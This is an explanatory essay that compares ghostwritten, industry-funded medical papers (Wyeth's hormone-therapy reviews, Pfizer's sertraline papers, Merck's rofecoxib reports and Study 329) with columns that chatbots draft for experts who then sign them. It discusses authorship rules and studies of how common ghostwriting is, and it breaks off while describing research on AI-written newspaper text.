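# AI-drafted text under human bylines: what medical ghostwriting teaches about expert testimony

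## What a byline, a ghostwriter and an AI draft are

In medical ghostwriting, a drug company's writer drafts a scientific paper and an academic signs it. Readers see the academic's name and often learn nothing about the writer or the company that paid. AI-drafted expert text is a column, report or paper that a chatbot writes at an expert's request and the expert signs. Readers again see only the expert's name, though no other person is missing from the byline.

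A byline is the name or names under which a text appears. Many texts carry the name of someone who did not write them. Few people object when the text is a politician's speech, but people in medicine came to object strongly to the practice. *What should be done to tackle ghostwriting in the medical literature?* (2009), a debate in the journal *PLoS Medicine* between a researcher, an editor and a professional medical writer, defines ghostwriting as a substantial contribution to a manuscript "without attribution or disclosure". At the extreme, a company hires writers to produce papers that promote its products, hides their role and presents academic physicians as the authors.

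AI drafting became a matter of public argument in August 2026, when a reporter asked the investor Stanley Druckenmiller whether AI had helped draft his *Wall Street Journal* column attacking the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Druckenmiller answered "Of course" and compared the practice to using a calculator (Peck, 2026, *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*). The newspaper had not told its readers about the use of AI and added no notice afterwards (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). Paul Gigot, who edits the opinion pages, said it mattered whether a column reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it.

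### What a reader takes from a name

Readers infer at least three things from a byline: who did the thinking, who checked the text, and who can answer questions about it. Gigot's two tests cover the first and add a question about credentials, but neither covers checking. That may not matter much for Druckenmiller's column, which was interesting mainly for what a famous investor thinks about the bond market. It matters more for a paper on a drug trial, because readers cannot see the patients or the data and have to assume that the people on the byline did.

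To suppose that is to rely on testimony, which is someone's statement that something is so, offered as a reason to believe it. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), is the classic account of why everyone has to rely on testimony. Hardwig began with a list of his own beliefs for which he had no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. In his formula, a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a proposition. B may never have looked into the matter, may lack the training to do so, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argued that B's belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become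 less rational as their society learned more. B would still depend on experts when vetting A, since vetting mostly means asking other experts.

Hardwig held that B's reasons support the belief that A knows what A is talking about, and above all that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, rather than the truth of the proposition itself. He granted in a footnote that some philosophers would also call them evidence for the proposition, but replied that they depend on A's reasons either way. It follows fairly directly that if the person on the byline of a signed text made no inquiry, B's belief loses its support, even if the text is true and even if somebody else did the work.

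Laypeople need not always defer to experts. Hardwig conceded that where the best experts disagree, a layperson has no method for deciding and should suspend belief if possible. A layperson may also refuse to defer because the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from them. In a seminar, these objections would look like personal attacks, and fellow experts need them less because they can test the arguments themselves. Lay readers have little else to go on, but they can raise such objections only if they know who is speaking, so they can't when a company's writer is hidden. When a chatbot drafts the text, the signer's interests are as visible as before, but the reader cannot tell whether the inquiry ever took place.

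### The jobs one name may cover

Someone who writes alone does five jobs: having the ideas, choosing the words, checking the result, approving it for publication and answering for it afterwards. Because one person so often does all five, they are easy to mistake for a single job. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman similarly divided the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sound, the author selects the sentiments and the words that express them, and the principal is the person "who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary talk one person fills all three roles, but institutions have long separated them. *Participation* (2004), by the anthropologists Charles and Marjorie Goodwin, gives the example of a press secretary (the animator) who reads out the words of a speechwriter (the author) on behalf of a head of state (the principal).

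Goffman's scheme explains why a ghostwritten speech deceives hardly anyone. The audience wants to know what the head of state is committed to, and the speech commits the head of state whoever wrote it. The scheme needs two adjustments for written expert opinion. The author's role has to be split, because Goffman's author picks both the sentiments and the words, whereas an expert working with a chatbot may pick only the sentiments. Checking has to be added, because none of the three roles includes it and it is much of what readers want from an expert. The table shows a typical division of the resulting five jobs in three kinds of text, though actual cases vary.

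| Job | Head of state's speech | Ghostwritten drug paper, at the extreme | Column a chatbot drafts from a one-line request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ideas | Head of state and advisers | Company | Mostly the model; the expert picks topic and side |
| Choosing the words | Speechwriter | Hired writer | Model |
| Checking | Staff | Company, and the signer if willing | The expert, or nobody |
| Approving | Head of state | Company, then the signer | The expert |
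| Answering for it | Head of state | The signer | The expert |

In the last two columns, the signer approves the text and takes responsibility for it but may have contributed very little else. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make the text the signer's own testimony.

Splitting the jobs is not wrong in itself. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on charmed particle production. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then divided into five regional groups to analyse it, working through 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that showed charm. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. A few of those closest to the data wrote a draft, and the team met to argue over the methods of analysis and the presentation. Anyone could see from the byline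 that many people had shared the work.

### Authors, ghosts and guests in medical journals

Medical journals have tried to say exactly which jobs earn a place on the byline. The rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these criteria:

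1. "Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or else to "the acquisition, analysis, or interpretation of data";
2. "Drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content";
3. "Final approval of the version to be published";
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

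The list matches the five jobs fairly well, but the second criterion allows an author to review the draft critically instead of writing it. ICMJE therefore does not object to hired writers as such. Under its rules, writing assistance, language editing and proofreading do not alone qualify anyone as an author, and people who meet fewer than four criteria belong in the acknowledgments, with a note of what they did. An author should be able to say which colleague is responsible for which part, and the corresponding author should remain available after publication to respond to critiques. Among the changes ICMJE (2026) made in January is a rule that when academics work with people outside academia, such as company staff, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis.

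Two kinds of false byline follow from these criteria. A ghost author contributed enough to be an author but is not named on the byline. An unnamed company statistician who analysed the trial, revised the manuscript and approved it would be a clear case. A guest author, or honorary author, is named without having contributed enough. An example would be a professor who joined after the company had finished the analysis and who approved the manuscript with a few changes of wording. One paper can have both, and *What should be done to tackle ghostwriting in the medical literature?* describes the combination as the extreme form of the practice.

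It is harder to say whether a hired writer counts as an author. Someone who turns a company's tables into prose, with no say in the design or the analysis, meets the second criterion and arguably not the first, so strictly that writer is a contributor who deserves an acknowledgment. But whoever drafts a paper's discussion section has a fair claim to have interpreted the data, and a company could still keep such a writer from qualifying as an author by never asking for final approval. ICMJE forbids using the criteria to exclude colleagues by denying them the chance to review or approve the paper. That rule protects only people who already meet the first criterion, though, so whether it covers the writer depends on how one reads "interpretation". The definition in the 2009 debate avoids this problem because it requires only that a substantial contribution went undisclosed.

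A chatbot cannot be a ghost author under these rules, because ICMJE bars AI tools from authorship on the grounds that they cannot be responsible for a work's "accuracy, integrity, and originality". But a researcher who uses one can be a guest author. A researcher who asks for a review article on a topic, skims the result and submits it has given final approval and accepted accountability, but has done little to meet the first two criteria. ICMJE asks researchers to disclose AI writing help in the acknowledgments. Readers learn from this that a tool was used, but not whether the person on the byline did enough of the work to qualify as an author.

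All of this applies to medical journals. Opinion pages have no comparable test of authorship. Gigot, as an editor, asked for an original argument and a credible author, which is less than the ICMJE criteria require.

### How much of the writing a chatbot does

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. The text it learned from, called its training corpus, usually includes many articles with people's names on them.

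Chatbots run on language models, and they can help with writing a little or a lot. The lightest help is correcting a finished manuscript. For example, an author might use the editing tool in Microsoft 365, which catches misspellings and clumsy grammar but doesn't change the argument.

Condensing goes further, because someone has to decide what to drop. Ricardo Hausmann, an economist at Harvard, published a *Financial Times* column in August 2026 that criticised US tariffs and drew on more than twenty years of his own research. Some days later the newspaper added a note at the top explaining that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that the paper's code forbids using AI in writing. Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, called this a clear breach of the rules but was much less sure how serious it was. The piece quoted Ren LaForme of the journalism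 institute Poynter, who had asked, "When does an editing tool become a writing tool?"

Expanding a text is the opposite of summarizing it. A health economist types six lines of notes, each with a claim and a figure, and asks for 800 words. Unlike a faithful summary, which adds nothing to its source, the expanded text has to include material that wasn't in the notes. The model supplies the connecting steps, the examples and the answer to an obvious objection.

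The human contributes least when an AI generates text from a bare request. The same economist types "write an op-ed against sugar taxes" and gets a complete column, having contributed only a topic and a side. The term "AI expansion" covers drafting from notes as well as from a bare request, because both turn a person's short input into a longer text.

*Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, puts language correction in one class and puts generating text from prompts, significantly expanding or rewriting it, and producing machine summaries in another. Hausmann's kind of condensing does not fit neatly into either. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, propose a list of 18 research tasks that separates idea generation,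 drafting, and editing or rewriting. Their proposed dividing line is whether AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", but they allow that this line may vary by field. A philosopher, for example, might regard language editing as substantive where others think it routine.

A scale of this kind measures only how much of the text came from the model. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale is enough, because a passage can be wholly AI-generated and carefully reviewed, or the product of a long conversation in which the person kept firm control. It can also take its central idea from a chatbot without containing a sentence the chatbot wrote. Xexéo therefore records the form of the help, how the text was produced and the review it received as separate facets, with intent, control and traceability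 as optional additions. The objection is a good one, because an expert who expands six lines of notes with AI and then verifies every added claim may give readers more of what they want from a byline than one who writes each word unaided and checks nothing.

Public reaction in August 2026 did not follow the scale either. Hausmann had used AI to shorten his own longer draft and was widely criticized, including by other academics. Druckenmiller had used it to help draft his column and, as Peck reported, won praise from finance commentators, including a former Federal Reserve economist. It is unclear from Druckenmiller's public remarks how much of the column began as his notes and how much as the model's suggestions.

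## Ghost and guest authors in industry-funded medical papers

Most of what outsiders know about medical ghostwriting comes from lawsuits. Patients and state governments sued drug companies, their lawyers obtained internal files, and judges later unsealed some of them. There are few other sources because, as Sismondo notes in *Ghost Management* (2007), the writers, the academics who sign and the companies that pay all have an interest in keeping quiet. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* counts six drugs with well-documented cases and names five more whose files were still under seal at publication. The unsealed files show in detail how companies produced particular papers, but they are a poor guide to how often this happened because they come only from companies that were sued.

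### Hormone therapy: Wyeth and DesignWrite

The most complete set of files concerns hormone therapy for menopausal women. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims against the drug company Wyeth over breast cancers that they linked to Prempro, a pill combining estrogen with a synthetic hormone called a progestin. *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents, which Fugh-Berman (2010) used in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to trace the articles from planning to publication. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation and so was not a neutral reader, but the article quotes the documents at length and anyone can look them up.

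Doctors in the 1990s prescribed hormones for hot flashes and in the hope of preventing heart disease, dementia and other illnesses of old age. In 1998, a randomized trial found no heart benefit in women who already had heart disease. In 2002, a second randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found no heart benefit in healthy women either, and found more breast cancer and strokes among those taking hormones. Wyeth's publication programme began before the first trial's results and continued after the second's.

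Wyeth's main contractor was DesignWrite, a "medical education and communication company", the industry's term for a firm that produces articles, talks and courses for drug makers. In a 1997 plan, DesignWrite told Wyeth that doctors rely heavily on journal articles for credible information about drugs. It recommended letters, case reports, editorials and short reviews alongside full-length articles, because journals publish short pieces quickly. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on publications, and in 2002 management asked for at least one study a month.

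Journal articles also had a legal advantage, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not treat them as promotion, and a company may not promote a drug in the United States for a use the FDA has not approved. DesignWrite's articles discussed estrogen as protection against Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, failing eyesight and wrinkles, all uses Wyeth could not have advertised. Review articles suited this purpose because they need no new data. One internal presentation advised staff to "identify data gaps" and fill them with review papers.

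In 1997 Wyeth assigned DesignWrite to draft 20 review articles at $20,000 each, a price that later rose to $25,000. It also paid $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro. Planners could decide on a paper's message before it had an author. At a meeting in June 2000, they suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The writer's assignment form asked for a discussion of "why progestins may not be responsible" for the disease in women on hormone therapy. The paper came out under Eden's name in 2003, a year after the Women's Health Initiative had linked hormone therapy to an increased risk of breast cancer. It concluded that laboratory studies gave no physiological reason to implicate progestin.

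DesignWrite sent its first draft to Wyeth, worked the company's comments into a second draft, and only then sent the approved version to the academic who would sign it. A third draft incorporated the signer's comments, if there were any, and DesignWrite then helped submit the paper to a journal. Some academics saw an outline before the drafting began. "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" a DesignWrite supervisor wrote to one of them, Sandra Leiblum, who wrote back to ask whether she would be more of an editor than the main writer.

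The firm treated signers as largely interchangeable. One planning document records moving a doctor's name from one manuscript to another, and others describe reviews as "opinion leader–endorsed" before the reviews existed. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone received money for signing. In 1999, when a colleague asked whether old papers could be reused under new names, Gerald Burr of Wyeth replied that "you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". He wrote that the new signers should start from the ghostwriter's draft because Wyeth owned the draft but not the published article.

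Some signers did real work. Leiblum found many factual errors in her draft and thought it made too much of hormones and too little of relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her many changes. Another signer tried unsuccessfully to have the ghostwriter named as a co-author. A third sent a manuscript to a journal without asking, and DesignWrite then gave him an updated draft to work from. Planners were happy to accept changes that kept the marketing message. When one author wanted to shorten a paper on early bone loss for a practical audience, they agreed at a meeting, provided that the paper still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent it. Under the ICMJE criteria, Leiblum's critical revision would count towards authorship and a bare signature would not, but readers could not tell which of the two a signer had contributed.

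DesignWrite also answered the journals' reviewers. When one reviewer objected to a sentence about the lack of a definitive causal link between estrogen and breast cancer, the ghostwriter replied that the suggested revision was "not justified". The company's own writer was therefore defending the company's argument in peer review, while the manuscript carried an academic's name.

The last step was distribution. A 2001 supplement to the journal *Women's Health in Primary Care* went to 128,000 physicians, and Wyeth bought another 1,500 copies for its sales force. The supplement came from a meeting in Philadelphia organized by Wyeth and DesignWrite, who chose the speakers, assigned their topics and drew up the messages the talks should convey, including that the evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer was weak. DesignWrite then turned the speakers' slides into articles. Wyeth paid $413,140.60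 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing medical education, which let doctors earn credit by taking a test on the contents. The printed text acknowledged an educational grant from Wyeth and attributed all opinions to the authors, but did not mention DesignWrite.

The documents do not show how many prescriptions followed. Fugh-Berman thinks marketing messages in credible journals "almost certainly" contributed to millions of women using hormones they had no medical need for. That is a reasonable inference from what Wyeth was willing to pay, but nobody has measured the effect.

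### Ghost management, sertraline and rofecoxib

Wyeth controlled more than DesignWrite's writing. Sismondo uses the term "ghost management" for the way a company and its agents shape several steps in producing a paper, from the research and analysis to the writing and choice of journal, while leaving few visible traces.

Hidden planning can matter more than hidden writing because most of the decisions that determine a paper's conclusion come before or after the drafting. Someone chooses the rival drug, the doses, the patients, the length of the trial and the outcomes to measure, and each choice can favour a product without putting a false sentence in the report. Later, someone decides which results become papers, how many papers, when and where. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes these opportunities one by one and notes that journals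 contain too many industry trials with positive results. An academic who wrote every word personally would change none of this. Someone reading one paper closely would not see the effect of selecting which papers to publish, but that selection affects doctors who search the literature and independent researchers who combine published trials in a systematic review.

Trial agreements suggest that companies often keep some influence over publication. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* examined 647 protocols (the plans that researchers file before a trial) for trials with industry involvement, which ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to review manuscripts or to disapprove them. Researchers later published 268 of the trials with an accessible agreement,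 and in 197 of those cases the paper did not mention the agreement. The 86% overstates outright control, because a right to review is much weaker than a right to veto.

A lawsuit gave the psychiatrist David Healy access to a January 1999 status report on Pfizer's publication plan for sertraline, the antidepressant it sells as Zoloft. The agency Current Medical Directions was tracking 85 sertraline manuscripts for Pfizer, including when each had gone to a journal, what revisions the editors wanted and when publication was due. The report listed the author of some manuscripts as "TBD" (to be determined). Most of the papers later appeared in journals with academics on the byline.

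Healy and Cattell's *Interface between authorship, industry and science in the domain of therapeutics* (2003) compares the agency's papers with other articles on sertraline from the same period. As Sismondo summarizes it, the agency's papers appeared in more prominent journals and had nearly twice as many authors, who had on average published twice as much. Other researchers cited these papers an average of 20.2 times each, against 7.7 for the rest. Healy and Cattell also judged that they were uniformly favourable to the drug and said little about its side effects. The citation gap is hard to interpret, because papers in prominent journals attract citations anyway and the agency was handling Pfizer's most important results.

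Sismondo used the list to estimate how much of the literature one agency could manage. A Medline search for 1998 to 2000 found 211 articles with "sertraline" in the title and 479 with it as a keyword. The 85 manuscripts on the list equal 40% of the first group and 18% of the second. Both percentages are slightly too high because not all 85 manuscripts were published. They estimate the share of papers the agency managed, but the document does not establish who drafted each one.

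A third set of files concerns rofecoxib, the painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Joseph Ross and three colleagues analysed the files in *JAMA* in 2008. According to EASE's *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting* (2008), a summary for science editors, they found that Merck employees wrote trial manuscripts on which academics often appeared as first author. Bartz, in *JAMA article on ghostwriting medical studies*, points to a draft with the placeholder "External author?". Ross and colleagues had seen the files as paid consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the magazine The Rheumatologist. Still, Jeffrey Lisse, first author of a rofecoxib trial report that omitted some participants' deaths, described a similar process to *The New York Times*. He said that Merck had "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial"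 and written the first version before sending it to him for editing.

### Study 329

The longest-running dispute over a ghostwritten paper concerns paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. Study 329 compared it with a placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial. In July 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

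Sally Laden, the medical writer who drafted the paper by most critics' account, was not among its 22 named authors. The published version credited her with editorial assistance. In *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable*, Healy (2026), a critic who worked on the later reanalysis, writes that company staff concluded in October 1998 that the results of Study 329 and a second trial would not convince the FDA. According to Healy, they also concluded that saying so publicly would be bad for business, and that the company should therefore publish the good parts. *JAMA* rejected the resulting manuscript before the child psychiatry journal accepted it. The authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten.

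Researchers commit in advance to a trial's primary outcomes, the measures that will decide whether the drug worked. In Study 329, paroxetine was not statistically significantly better than placebo on any of these. The support for it came from secondary measures, and a researcher who checks enough of these will usually find some that favour the drug by chance. On its French website, as Healy quoted it in July 2026, GSK concedes that paroxetine failed on the primary outcomes but still describes it as beneficial because it did significantly better on four of six secondary measures. An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 called it "a failed trial". American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015), after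 a marketing campaign that credited Study 329 with showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal charges over several drugs. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that the government said in the plea agreement that GSK had hired contractors to ghostwrite "false and misleading" articles, including one on paroxetine in adolescents.

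Independent researchers reanalysed Study 329 from the trial's own records and published the results in the *BMJ* in 2015. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, they obtained the original case report forms, which trial doctors fill in for each patient, for 34% of the participants. They reclassified events that the company had coded under vague terms such as "emotional lability" when the forms described suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety. Because they saw the forms for only about a third of the patients, their count of harms could still be too low.

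The 2001 paper nevertheless remains in the literature. George Murgatroyd's *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026) lists retraction requests that the journal turned down or ignored in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who killed themselves after taking Paxil, sued the journal's publisher, Elsevier, and the academy that owns the journal under a consumer protection law in September 2025. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of unresolved doubts. The paper had been cited 451 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice did not specify the concerns, and Peter Doshi, a senior editor at the *BMJ*, called it "devoid of detail".

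A judge dismissed Murgatroyd's suit on 24 March 2026 without ruling on whether the paper was fraudulent. The law covers goods that people buy for personal or household use, and the judge held that Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown that a journal article is one, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Murgatroyd may file again, and Healy wrote in July that he was preparing to. The journal was still reviewing the paper and had not retracted it. Healy goes too far in taking the case as proof that journals never retract company papers, since one retracted a review of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2025 over hidden company involvement, though it took 25 years.

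### How common it is

Researchers have tried to measure ghost authorship mainly by asking authors and by comparing what a company planned with what a journal printed.

In a 1998 study, Annette Flanagin and colleagues confidentially surveyed corresponding authors about research reports, reviews, editorials and opinion pieces that six medical journals had published in 1996. They received answers about 809 articles, a response rate of 69%, and found that 11.5% had a ghost author. Joseph Wislar, Flanagin and others repeated the survey for articles from 2008 and reported in 2011 that the share had fallen to 7.9%. Guest authors were more common, and the share of articles with one fell only slightly, from 19.3% to 17.6%.

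Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, compared trial protocols with the published papers. They started from 274 protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of these trials, 172 were never started, never finished or never published. Of the 102 published trials, 56 had industry support. The team excluded 12 of these because academics had initiated them, which left a sample of 44. They called a paper ghost-authored if anyone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript was named neither as an author nor in the acknowledgments.

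| Study | Evidence | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanagin and colleagues | Authors' own answers | 809 articles of all kinds, 1996 | An unnamed contributor who deserved authorship | 11.5% |
| Wislar and colleagues | Authors' own answers | 622 articles of all kinds, 2008 | The same | 7.9% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Protocols against papers | 44 industry-initiated trials | Protocol author, analyst or writer missing from the paper | 75% |
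| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Protocols against papers | The same 44 trials | The same, but including people named only in the acknowledgments | 91% |
| Sismondo | One agency's internal list | Articles on sertraline, 1998–2000 | A manuscript that the agency was managing | 18–40% |

Signers have reason not to admit that they left someone out, and those with the most to hide may not reply. That explains only some of the gap, because even if every author who ignored Flanagin's survey had a ghost, the share would be only about 40%. The samples also differ, since the surveys included editorials, academic studies and other work in which no company had any part, while Gøtzsche and colleagues looked only at trials that companies had started.

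The definition of a ghost author probably matters most. In 31 of the 33 trials with a ghost, the missing person was a statistician. Companies ran or controlled most of the analyses, yet only three of the 44 papers named a statistician as an author. The 75% therefore largely measures unnamed company statisticians and is much weaker evidence about unnamed writers. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, argued that the study probably undercounted writers, because protocols and papers are usually written by people in different departments, and often at different firms. Wager also noted that a protocol cannot record later staff changes. Typically, about five years passed between protocol and paper, so some of the missing people may have changed jobs.

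None of these figures describes current practice. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (2026) calls the estimates old and attributes their spread to differences in method and scope. It seems safe to say that most papers on industry trials in the 1990s left out someone who had done important work. Nobody knows how many did not name the writer, as happened with the Wyeth papers.

### Three kinds of harm

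A ghostwritten paper can mislead through its content, by concealing the interests behind it, or by borrowing its named authors' authority, and each of these can occur without the others.

Slanted content is the most serious problem for patients, and Study 329 is the clearest case. But papers can be slanted without a ghost author. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite an analysis of randomized trials that found the odds of recommending the experimental drug were 5.3 times higher when a for-profit organization had funded the trial, after adjusting for how well the drug worked. Most of those papers presumably had real authors. Sismondo accordingly regards ghostwriting and honorary authorship as scientific problems only when they bias the science towards particular interests.

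Concealing an interest harms readers even when every sentence in a paper is true, because the layperson Hardwig describes cannot allow for an interest that nobody has revealed. The rofecoxib files suggest that concealment was more common where opinion mattered more. Ross and colleagues found that 22 of 24 trial reports disclosed Merck's funding, while only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either the company's sponsorship or payments to the author. A true disclosure can also leave out the important part. The journal supplement on hormone therapy named Wyeth as a donor but omitted the firm that had drafted the articles.

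Guest authors lend a paper the authority of their names. In *What should be done to tackle ghostwriting in the medical literature?*, Gøtzsche recalls a colleague saying that in his country it mattered more to know a paper's authors than its methods, since some professors lent their names to almost anything for enough money. A reader who trusts such a professor's judgement on a drug gets the manufacturer's judgement instead. Guest authorship can also occur without commercial interest, as when a department adds its chair to a paper out of politeness. In *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, McHenry (2010) objects that because universities promote people for their publications, academics who use ghostwriters gain an unfair advantage over those who do their own work.

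### The medical writers' defence

Professional medical writers say that their help is good and that the fault lies in keeping it secret. Doctors who run trials may be slow or poor writers, and a trial that nobody writes up is no use to patients. Max Lagnado, whom Sismondo quotes, argued that professional writers can "benefit the scientific community when used in a responsible manner". In its guidelines, the European Medical Writers Association asks that papers acknowledge writers, and holds that someone who joins only at the writing stage usually does not qualify as an author. Wager, who helped write the guidelines, observed that many writers do not feel able to take public responsibility for a study they did not run.

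Some evidence suggests that medical writers improve trial reports. In a 2016 study in *BMJ Open*, William Gattrell and colleagues compared 110 trial reports that declared a medical writer's help with 123 that did not. They checked each report for 12 items that trial reports often leave out or describe badly. Of the reports with declared help, 39% covered at least half of the items completely, compared with 21% of the others. Peer reviewers were also more likely to find the English acceptable in reports with declared help. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells medical writing. The comparison was also not randomized, so the difference may be partly due to the larger budgets of trials that can afford a writer.

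The defence answers the charge of secrecy well but the worry about content less well, because a skilled writer is useful to whoever is paying. Complete Healthcare Communications, one of the agencies in Sismondo's survey, advertised a staff of 40 writers, editors and librarians and an 80% acceptance rate at journals. It quoted an academic who said, "I'm not used to working with such excellent writers!" The agency also sold publication plans to drug companies. Gattrell's checklist tests whether a report describes its methods and results fully, but a complete report can still overstate what the drug did.

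## AI expansion and how much of it reaches policy debate

A hired medical writer works from a company's trial tables and can call the statistician when a number looks wrong. A chatbot expanding an expert's notes works from those notes, its training, and sometimes web search results. If the notes are short, most of the column has to come from the chatbot.

### What a model adds to three lines

Suppose a transport economist wants to publish a column on bus fares and types three lines into a chatbot:

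1. Write an 800-word op-ed against making city buses free.
2. Main point: riders want more frequent buses more than cheaper ones.
3. Mention that our city cut its night routes last year.

Seconds later the economist has a complete column. The table gives seven sentences that it might contain, all of them invented for this example.

| Sentence in the column | What kind of sentence it is | Who supplied it |
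|---|---|---|
| "What riders want most is a bus that turns up." | Main claim | Economist |
| "Last year the city cut its night routes." | Local fact | Economist |
| "Think of a nurse who finishes at eleven and finds the last bus gone." | Example | Model, working from the local fact |
| "Where cities have abolished fares, many of the new passengers used to walk." | Supporting claim | Model |
| "Free travel would probably help some poor households." | Concession with a hedge | Model |
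| "But fares are only part of the story." | Transition | Model |
| "The council should run a bus every ten minutes on its main routes." | Recommendation | Model |

The nurse and the transition do little harm, provided nobody takes the nurse for a real person. The sentence about people who used to walk is riskier because it is a factual claim. It may well be true, and a transport economist may know the research behind it. But if the economist signs the column without checking the claim, readers will assume that somebody did.

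The word "probably" is misleading in a less obvious way. An economist who writes it unaided has thought about poor households and concluded that they would gain, though not for certain. In the expanded column, it appears because opinion pieces usually concede something at about this point. The recommendation commits the economist to a level of service, and therefore a cost, that they may never have worked out.

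### The information limit

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded, limits how much of the economist's thinking the column can hold. If M is the economist's thinking about buses, P the prompt and T the finished text, then the mutual information I(M;T) measures how much a reader of T learns about M. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

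Assume that M affects T only through P. Once the prompt is fixed, any remaining variation in the text comes from the model and has nothing to do with what the economist thinks, so I(M;T|P) = 0. The information that the prompt and the text together hold about M can be split in two ways:

I(M;P,T) = I(M;P) + I(M;T|P) = I(M;T) + I(M;P|T)

Since I(M;T|P) is zero, I(M;T) = I(M;P) − I(M;P|T). Mutual information is never negative, and therefore

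I(M;T) ≤ I(M;P).

This is the data processing inequality. A reader cannot learn more about the economist's thinking from the column than from the three lines.

Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At that rate, the prompt holds under 200 bits and an 800-word column about 4,500. If the economist had written every word, any of those 4,500 bits could have reflected the economist's thinking, but at most 200 can in the expanded column. These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than twenty to one.

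The assumption can fail because some chatbots keep a memory of earlier conversations, and a model may have learned from the economist's published papers and draw on them if the prompt gives the economist's name. In either case, some of M could reach the text without passing through the three lines, and the limit would have to include it.

The economist can also add information after the model has finished. Asking for eight drafts and picking one adds at most three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. Choosing whether to approve or discard a single draft adds at most one bit. Rewriting a paragraph can add as much information as the new paragraph contains, and a long conversation of corrections may add as much as writing the column by hand. This fits Xexéo's point that the share of words a model wrote does not measure how much control the person kept.

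However, bits do not measure importance. If the economist has verified the claim about former walkers, that one fact may matter more to a reader than a page of the economist's own phrasing. The inequality also doesn't limit how much the column can tell readers about buses, because a model trained on extensive transport research can produce true and useful claims that the economist didn't know. The reader may then learn something about free buses without learning whether the economist had any reason to believe it, and on Hardwig's account a layperson relies on those reasons.

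### How often newspapers print it

Outsiders almost never see the prompts behind published columns, so researchers rely on AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The largest study of this kind is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). It used a commercial detector called Pangram, which estimates how likely it is that a model wrote each segment of a text, then labels the whole text as human-written, mixed or AI-generated. Two of the study's eight researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report, and Spero is the company's chief executive.

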